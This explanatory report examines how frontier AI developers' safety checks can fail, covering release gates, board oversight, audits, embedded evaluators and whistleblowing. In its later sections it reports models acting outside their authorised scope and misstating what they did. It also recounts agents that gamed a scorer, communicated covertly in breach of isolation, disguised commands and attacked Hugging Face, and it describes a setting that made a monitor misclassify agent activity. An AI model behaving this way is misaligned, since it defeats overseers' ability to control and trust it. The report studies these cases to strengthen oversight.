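A release gate can also fail when a partner deploys the model before the reviewers have finished. Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, when the company disbanded her team, which studied readiness for highly advanced AI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) describes this as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* adds that Altman hadn't told the directors about the deployment.

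Campbell said that the model itself did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and know that people were reliably following its safety processes. If partners release models before the safety process is complete, staff may be used to it by the time a model is dangerous. Vaughan described this kind of drift in her study of Challenger.

Microsoft had access to the model and could put it in its own products, so OpenAI's staff couldn't prevent an early launch just by withholding approval. One technical solution is for the developer to keep the model on its own servers, or encrypt the copy it sends, and give the partner access only after the reviewers sign off. Otherwise, the contract has to forbid early use, and the developer has to detect any breach.

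Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. Her opinion is weak evidence of whether OpenAI followed its own rules, but it is relevant to whether Musk was a convincing champion of AI safety.

### What the directors said, and Altman's reply

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive, which should have been the strongest check on a release decision, but they could only use that power if they knew what was happening. Tasha McCauley, one of the four directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board did not have "a high degree of confidence at all" that it was getting the information it needed to make informed decisions. She also said that Altman's behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events", and that the board was hearing that others were copying his dishonesty. Shivon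 Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication to the board. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children.

Toner had already made a more specific complaint in a 2024 podcast. Slashdot's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* quotes her as saying that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. At the trial, she described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight", according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

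Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the dismissal, told the podcast in response that an independent review had found the directors' decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security". This contradicts Toner less than it appears to, because directors can dismiss a chief executive when they no longer trust what he tells them, without believing that any particular product is unsafe. OpenAI published a summary of the review's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators examined Toner's claims about safety processes.

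Altman testified on 12 May. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Molo listed Murati, Toner, McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, as witnesses who had said under oath that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he did not know what they had said but disagreed. DW reported that he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and answered "I do not think so" when Molo asked whether he had misled people in business. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. These general denials do not specifically address Murati's account of the legal exemption.

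Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the directors in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. But he also said that he later signed a letter supporting Altman's return, to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

OpenAI's board had little power in practice, despite its formal authority. The four directors signed Sam Altman's dismissal on 16 November 2023. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) recounts that within days more than 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign, although her complaints had helped persuade the directors to act. Altman returned on condition that the old board leave. Employees and Microsoft have no role in OpenAI's formal decision rules, but together they had overridden the board. A director who now considers stopping a launch against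 the chief executive's wishes knows that the board lost that dispute.

Molo also pointed out that Altman is chief executive of both OpenAI's non-profit foundation and the business it oversees. Asked whether he could fire himself if he misbehaved, Altman said he had "no present intent of doing so".

Musk had asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership, but Altman was still chief executive in the autumn of 2026. The dispute was over whether OpenAI's leaders had broken commitments to run it as a charity. OpenAI argued in closing that no evidence showed any such commitments, or any restrictions on Musk's donations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Jurors didn't need to decide whether Altman had told Murati the truth about the legal department, and no court has ruled on it. Murati gave her account under oath, and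 Altman disputes it in general terms. Campbell also testified under oath about the Indian deployment. The claim about the three GPT-4 enhancements has weaker support because it comes from a journalist's reporting.

### Models already in use inside the company

An approval requirement that applies only to public release also fails to cover use by a developer's own staff. Charnock and colleagues write that companies use internal models for work that includes generating training data, running evaluations and doing safety research. Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex releases.

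Using a model internally before its release can put pressure on the people who later decide whether to release it. If hundreds of engineers have used the model for two months, an alarming test result means taking away a tool they depend on or explaining why they were given it. The decision-makers may also believe that two months without incident prove the model is safe, but staff mostly give it ordinary work, which is a poor test of what it would do for an attacker.

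In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, companies reported very different requirements for testing before broad internal use. One had no formal requirements, while another required the same risk management as for an external release. OpenAI said that models at the Critical level, or forecast to reach it, would need extra safeguards during development, and that it had no such models. In its 2026 index, the institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving staff broad access.

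OpenAI introduced its internal gate for GPT-6 Astra that same summer. The gate's blocking evaluations and period of restricted use address much of this criticism, because most staff get the model only after it has passed the gate. The company also had a more pressing reason to act, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

The law gives outsiders only limited information about such gates. Charnock and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 and the European code require developers to report on internal use without specifying what they should disclose. They recommend disclosing roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, which uses the company forbids, and how long the models usually run without human direction. If a regulator also knew when access began, it could work out whether staff had the model before the tests were finished.

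### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of the company stopping a release because of safety test results. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had sometimes acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests. It also misstated what it had done.

The testers' bad news evidently reached people who could act on it, and who did so despite a planned launch. Executives could have released the model with a warning in the system card, or called the results inconclusive. The readers of the internal report were therefore either honest or aware of the danger of ignoring it.

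The circumstances made honesty easier than usual. After the Hugging Face attack, executives knew that another incident in which an agent exceeded its permissions could be disastrous for the company, and regulators were already watching. The delay also turned out to be short, as OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 system card on 17 November. The Preparedness Framework gave the final decision to Altman or his delegate, so the case shows that OpenAI's leaders can say no to a launch when they agree with the evidence, but not what happens when the Safety Advisory Group wants to stop a launch and the chief executive doesn't.

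Compared with the Murati episode, the GPT-6.1 Astra case shows how much depends on whether a review takes place at all. The model went through internal tests, and the results gave executives a reason to stop that they would not have had without a review.

### Anthropic's changed pause commitment

A release gate also depends on what a company has promised to do after a bad result. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The AI Safety Index calls this a "walk-back" and recommends reversing it. It also finds that OpenAI, Google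 DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided similar pledges, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do.

The change could make it easier to report a dangerous result. Suppose an honest report that a model had crossed a threshold used to delay its launch by 90 days. If the company now pauses only when it has a significant lead, and staff think there is a 25% chance that it has one, the expected delay falls to about 23 days. Testers then have less reason to report a score of 22 as 18, and managers have less reason to ask them to. A strict rule can also encourage people to argue that a model is just under the threshold, because crossing it has such large consequences.

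Anthropic's later reports are consistent with this. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, and in September it reported that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. But it might have published the same conclusions under the old policy, so they are weak evidence about the new policy's effect.

There are also two reasons to expect the new rule to make misrepresentation more tempting. First, under the old rule, a company that reported a dangerous model would also report that it had stopped. Now it may have to say that it is going ahead with a dangerous model because a rival is close behind. Customers, regulators and courts would read that statement, so executives might prefer to describe the danger more mildly. Second, the new rule adds another judgement that the company could misrepresent. Whether Anthropic has a significant lead depends partly on its rivals' unreleased models,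 which it can't test and outsiders can't see. An executive who wants to avoid a pause could understate the lead without changing the test score.

The change probably makes testers less likely to falsify a score, because less now depends on the score alone. The executives and senior staff who describe the risk and judge the competition now have more temptation to misrepresent them. This is harder for an outside checker to detect, because a score can be compared with transcripts, but there is much less to compare with a claim about a company's lead over its competitors. Anthropic could reduce the problem by recording its estimate of that lead, and the evidence for it, before the test results arrive.

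## Internal audit and outside review

A reviewer can compare a published score with the test transcripts only if given access to them, and outsiders benefit only if they learn the result. Calling a reviewer "independent" guarantees neither access nor disclosure. It helps to ask who appoints the reviewer, who pays, who sets the scope, who grants access to the evidence, and who receives the report.

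Suppose again that a model scored 22 against a threshold of 20, and a manager wants the system card to say 18. A manager who appoints the checker can choose a lenient one, and one who pays the checker can drop a strict one. If the manager sets the scope, they can direct the checker to the chemistry tests instead. If they control access, they can supply only the transcripts that support the 18, and if they receive the report, they can withhold it. Any one of these powers may be enough to compromise the check, so an outside firm that the manager hires can be less independent than an employee whom only the board can dismiss.

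### Where internal audit fits in a company

Most listed companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the model and argues that AI developers should adopt the part they seem to lack. Internal audit is a unit inside a company that checks its controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Applied to safety evaluations, the model looks roughly like this:

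| Line | Job | Who does it at an AI developer | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Makes the product and manages its risks | Engineers who train the model, and testers who work alongside them | Executives |
| Second | Advises, monitors and challenges the first line | Risk and safety staff who review the tests | Executives |
| Third | Checks whether the other two do their jobs | Internal audit | Board |

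OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team both belong in the middle row. Either group could catch a false score, but neither would count as internal audit unless it reported to the board and took no part in the decisions it checked.

Directors need this separate source because most of them work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. In a company with both, a chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and a chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that estimate. For example, an internal auditor could have read the joint committee's records on GPT-4 and told OpenAI's directors how many of the three enhancements the committee had approved. But Schuett says it is hard to tell what an internal audit unit would have changed in the 2023 boardroom crisis as a whole.

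### The case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett argues that the people who evaluate a model during development are often the people who build it. They want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without realising it. An internal auditor could sit in on the discussion of the results and challenge a biased interpretation. The auditor could also ask why the company had never tested for a particular ability, or how well laboratory results predict the model's behaviour in real use.

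A company's safety framework needs the same scrutiny, because staff may treat it as a list of boxes to tick. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether they do. He also proposes that internal audit serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The link may not be causal, since a company that takes fraud seriously may also be more likely to fund a good audit unit.

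Schuett acknowledges three limits, the first of which is delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an internal auditor might well have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that a delay can also benefit the company, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is weak because it involved an embarrassing demonstration rather than a faulty test of dangerous abilities.

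The second limit, capture by management, is a more serious obstacle to detecting misrepresentation. The auditors formally answer to the board, but executives find informal ways to influence them. An auditor who hopes for a management job may also avoid offending the people who could offer one. Schuett therefore wants outside reviewers as well. The third limit is that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and no established method exists for auditing an AI developer. Schuett recommends that companies teach some auditors about AI and some AI specialists to audit.

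*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses practical choices, such as what an audit should examine. It can cover a model and its tests, the technical systems around the model, or the company's governance. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings stay valid longest because committees change more slowly than models. But governance auditors might confirm that the right committee met and received the right report without noticing that a figure in the report was wrong, for example 18 instead of 22. The paper gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known security flaws unpatched before a huge data breach in 2017.

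The company must also decide whether to use its own auditors or an outside firm. In-house auditors know the systems and can see secret material without taking it outside the company, but the public may doubt their independence. Those who come from the safety team need a waiting period first, because they may otherwise audit controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows the company less well, needs access to sensitive data, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company advice. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. A company can change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 but did most of it in-house by 2024.

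The timing of audits is harder to get right. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days. With annual audits, a false system card could go uncorrected while the industry released three more models. Quarterly audits would take far more of the safety staff's time. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement that a control works or a claim is true. A rapid review gives a more limited form of it and takes six to eight weeks, while OpenAI ran its GPT-4o tests in one week. An auditor who must finish before the launch would therefore add to the schedule pressure. It may be better to audit most results after release and require the company to publish any corrections, since a tester who expects that audit still has a reason to be honest.

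Auditors need information, which can range from policies and organisation charts to test logs and computer code. Seeing more technical material helps them reach better conclusions but increases the damage a leak could do. They need the logs to check a test score, so a company that offers only policies and interviews prevents the most useful kind of audit.

### Which developers have an internal audit unit

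In a 2024 version of his article, Schuett wrote that no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and allowed that a company might have one under another name. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that checks went beyond particular models and security certificates to cover governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

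The large listed companies, Alphabet and Meta, have internal audit departments that answer to a committee of directors, as listed companies usually do. These departments may not check dangerous-capability tests, since internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. OpenAI and Anthropic may need stronger audit functions as they prepare to list their shares, but these could also cover only the accounts. As of December 2026, the public record doesn't establish that any leading developer has an internal audit unit that covers its safety evaluations.

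### How an auditor could check one published claim

Suppose a model solved 22 of 40 simulated break-ins, but its system card reports 18 and states that internal reviewers agreed the model needed no extra safeguards. The auditor doesn't know the real figure.

The auditor first checks that the team tested the model the company released, by comparing the two models' digital fingerprints. If the developer recorded none, Brundage and colleagues suggest building statistical signatures of the models. For example, the auditor could put the same few thousand questions to both models and compare the patterns in their answers. A mismatch would mean that the figure of 18 might be accurate but describe a different model from the one released.

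Next, the auditor collects every run of the test. The evaluation team's list may be incomplete, but records of computing time offer a separate check. If one run takes 200 machine-hours and the team used 600 but listed only one run, two may be missing. They may have crashed, but the team should be able to produce what remains of them. The auditor then counts the successes in the transcripts. This should reveal whether someone changed a 22 to an 18, unless that person also altered the transcripts.

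The auditor also runs the test again. This is a good way to discover that the original team made too little effort at elicitation or described its method wrongly, but it can't reliably catch a small change to a score. If the model has about an even chance of passing each task, its total will typically vary by about three from one run to the next, so a model that scored 18 on the first run could score 21 on the second without anyone misreporting the result. Repeating the test ten times would give a better estimate of the model's ability, but the auditor would still need the original transcripts to prove that anyone had lied about the first run.

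The auditor then compares the internal report with the system card and reads the drafts in between to find each change that alters the meaning, such as replacing a number with "sometimes". For each change, the auditor asks who made it and why.

The interviews come last. The auditor should choose people from the test logs and the comments on drafts, since a list supplied by the manager may leave out anyone who objected, and should speak to each person alone. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, an auditor would have wanted to talk to the five people whose worrying answers the company revisited and to some of the eleven whose answers it did not.

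These steps could establish that the score was false and when it changed, but they might not show whether the executive who approved the card knew.

### The odds of catching a false result

An auditor rarely has time to re-run every test. If the auditor picks 10% of them at random, each misreported result has a 90% chance of being left out. With three misreported results, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Re-running 30% of the tests raises this to about 66%.

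| Share of tests re-run | One misreported result | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

Re-running a small sample of tests will therefore often expose repeated falsification but usually miss a single false result. The last column also applies to a tester who falsifies one result in each of ten releases. Even at a re-run rate of 10%, at least one of that tester's false results will more likely than not be re-run.

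The figures in the table hold only if a re-run always exposes a false result, which is too optimistic given how much scores vary. If re-runs expose false results only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of three falls to 14% with a 10% sample and 39% with a 30% sample. Also checking the original transcripts would partly offset this drop.

Audits can work better if auditors choose some tests deliberately and sample the rest at random. A system card might report 40 tests, of which only six affect whether the model crosses a threshold. Re-running all six checks the scores that would matter most if they were false, and randomly sampling the other 34 keeps staff from knowing which results they could alter without being caught. Cost is the main obstacle. A computer can repeat a simulated break-in for a few hundred dollars, but repeating Anthropic's virus trial would require finding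 new experts and giving them several days. For trials like that, an auditor may have to settle for checking the original data.

### A field experiment on who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a different arrangement would produce more honest reports.

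The old system already had rules meant to keep auditors honest. An auditor could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of anyone who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 for a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

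The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
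- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant as meeting the pollution standard. Many were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously clean result. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind, a drop of 23 percentage points. The effect held within audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time, which means that firms reported more truthfully where it paid to do so, rather than becoming more honest in general.

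The plants also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also explain why one part might fail without the others. Higher pay does little if a plant can still bribe the auditor, and repeat readings give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants keep hiring those known for leniency.

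AI developers differ from these factories in important ways. Two engineers can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment, but two evaluators may reasonably elicit different scores from the same model. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can test an advanced AI model, so assigning them at random would be difficult. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, and an accurate report on an AI model would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

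An AI developer that chooses and pays its auditor gives that auditor the same reason to please it that Gujarat's plants gave theirs. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and an outside body could appoint the auditors and have a second team repeat a sample of their work. Gujarat's three-year limit on how long an auditor could work for a plant suggests that rotating auditors isn't enough if the client still picks the next one.

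### How much an outside audit can establish

The word "audit" can mean a few weeks of sending questions to a model or years of access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
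| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; material misrepresentation | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
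| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

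The check on the 18 break-ins described above is mostly AAL-2 work. At that level, auditors repeat a sample of internal tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and interview staff from several teams, but they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is less of a problem when one tester has misled everyone else, because the rest of the company has no reason to hide the logs. It is a serious problem if executives are involved, since they control what the auditor sees.

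An audit can also assess one model correctly but misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this mistake, in which a developer has its best-known product thoroughly checked while a riskier model runs internally. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including models it never releases.

### Evaluators inside the company

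An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have struggled to spot this.

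The second assessment was the review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident that summer. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI.

Charnock and colleagues want these evaluators to work continuously and publish a detailed report at least once a quarter. A developer that refuses a request for information would have to explain why. It could remove sensitive details from the report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. Serious concerns would go to a senior safety employee, then to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government if nothing else worked.

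Developers worry that visiting evaluators will learn trade secrets, sometimes just by overhearing a conversation. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed computers, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. American law already imposes a one-year wait on some senior bank examiners before they can take paid work with a bank they have supervised. A similar rule would also protect evaluators' independence, because people who share an office with a company's staff may come to hope for a job there.

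They also suggest exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company see a damaging result and then block its publication. A compromise would be to let the developer withdraw but allow the evaluators to announce that it had.

Their proposals focus on how developers use AI internally rather than on the scores in system cards. The same access would help with both, since an evaluator who can see the test logs as employees do could look for missing runs without waiting for the company to choose which runs to send.

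### The Hugging Face incident and its review

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents have to break into software through a specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given them began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an internal software repository, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of these agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

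OpenAI had some warning, because agents had gained full administrator access to the same repository on 26 June and their activity had caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and switched to a fresh copy of the repository. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the following day agents were communicating through the new copy. These dates are relevant to the state attorneys general's allegation that OpenAI failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated, because they show that the company knew of a serious breach before the restart and had tried to fix it. The dates don't establish who approved the restart or what that person believed about the remaining risk.

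Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. The investigators spent six days on site in three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, and invited them back after they asked questions and pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, which it said were unredacted.

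OpenAI limited METR's review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training and a later period in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The review also didn't cover how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to change. METR didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims, so the two reports don't amount to one independently checked account.

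OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in METR's private version, and cut some details of how the main model was trained. METR stated that, except where its report said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and wrote that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Reviewers who depend on invitations can face this pressure even when they are unpaid. The investigators nevertheless stood by their substantive conclusions.

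The evidence had gaps too. METR estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, although METR found only small and obvious examples. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators caught several mistakes in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the main model or inspect infrastructure data directly.

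That main model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI never intended to release it. An audit confined to OpenAI's public products would have missed it, a problem that Brundage and colleagues had warned about in January.

OpenAI deserves credit for giving outsiders access while its own investigation was still under way, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent. One can still object that OpenAI chose restrictive terms yet gained a reputation for submitting to an independent investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an aircraft crash in the United States without the airline's permission, but no body has comparable power over AI developers' safety tests.

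METR itself has said that a full investigation would need to go further. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to its causes, including particular training runs, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. That could take weeks or months, whereas a narrower review can give the public basic facts sooner. The OpenAI review, which was of the narrower kind, established much of what the agents did but left the human decisions that allowed it largely unexamined.

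### Audit duties in law

The European Union's Code of Practice requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could do this job, but the Code lets each company choose who does it, including its own staff. Companies generally also need outsiders to test their models, because the Code calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators, as Charnock and colleagues note.

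Illinois' SB 315 is more direct, requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit whether they comply with the act's rules on safety frameworks. Developers must also explain in their frameworks how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An auditor could check much of this from documents, without repeating any tests. The developer also hires the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. If regulators want the audits to expose false results, they could have someone other than the developer choose the auditor, and require the auditor to re-run a random sample of tests.

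On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor over an unwelcome finding would face no legal penalty under it.

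## Whistleblowing

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of suspected wrongdoing or danger, whether internally, to an authority or to the public. An auditor who re-runs a small sample of tests will usually miss a single false score, but a colleague who watched the original run may already know about it. Insiders can also reveal things that never reach an auditor's files, such as what a manager said in a meeting. But whistleblowing depends on one employee taking a personal risk for the benefit of everyone who relies on the test results.

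### From noticing a false result to correcting it

Suppose again that a model solved 22 of 40 simulated break-ins and a manager changed the figure to 18 in the system card. Before a disclosure can correct the card, someone has to notice the discrepancy, recognise it as reportable, find a channel, expect protection, be believed, and reach a person who can change the card or stop the release. If each step has an independent 80% chance of success, all six succeed about 26% of the time. A stronger law against retaliation mainly reduces the fear of punishment and doesn't help a tester who never sees the published figure.

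The division of labour makes it easy to miss discrepancies between test results and the published system card. The engineer who ran the test may not read a 200-page system card, and the person who edits the card may never open the logs. Even someone who sees two different figures might assume that they came from different runs. Developers often restrict access to test data for good security reasons, but this leaves fewer people who could notice a false score.

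Employees may find it hard to recognise a serious concern as reportable when nobody has clearly broken a law. Changing a score is plainly wrong, but a tester who thinks the team had too little time for elicitation, or that managers reinterpreted a threshold to suit the launch, has only a professional judgement that colleagues can dispute. The staff who felt rushed when testing GPT-4o were in this position, before California's SB 53 existed. Staff running a hotline designed for fraud might close such a case because they find no violation, even though a rushed test of a dangerous model could matter more than many small frauds.

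Each channel a tester could use to report an altered score can have drawbacks. An internal report may go to the manager who changed the score, or to lawyers who represent the company. A regulator may have nobody who can interpret the test transcripts. A journalist can publish quickly, but the tester may have to break a confidentiality agreement to prove the story, and the transcripts may contain dangerous instructions that should stay secret.

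Anonymity offers less protection in a small team. If only five people saw a test result that is later reported, the manager has five suspects. Some of them may risk more than their salary. For example, a foreign researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

A tester who speaks up still has to convince someone. The manager can call the complaint a scientific disagreement, which it sometimes is. Two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring got an answer but, by their account, no extra security.

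Finally, a correction may come only after the model has been released. The standards that the Future of Life Institute uses to judge whistleblowing policies allow a company seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. When testing lasts only a week, as it did for GPT-4o, a tester could report a problem under those standards and hear back long after the launch. Companies need a faster route for concerns about a model they are about to release, ideally handled by someone who can postpone the release while they investigate.

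### OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, describes exit agreements that permanently barred former employees from criticising OpenAI or even mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Such terms seem to have been common since 2017, and more than 500 people may have signed them.

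A non-disparagement clause like this can hide a misreported test even if it doesn't mention safety, because a former tester who publicly called a system card misleading would be criticising the company. The secrecy also made it hard for staff to find out whether anyone had refused to sign, or what had happened to those who did.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets put its value at $1.7 million to $2 million. Refusing preserved his right to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still barred him from publishing its secrets.

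Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed the company to do so. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about these provisions and signed off on them, but the public record does not establish what he knew.

OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity and never would. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released people who had already signed, unless the clause was mutual. Even if OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, people had to decide whether to speak without knowing that it wouldn't.

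On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because it concentrates on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- Stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks.
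- Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Support a culture of open criticism.
- Refrain from punishing staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

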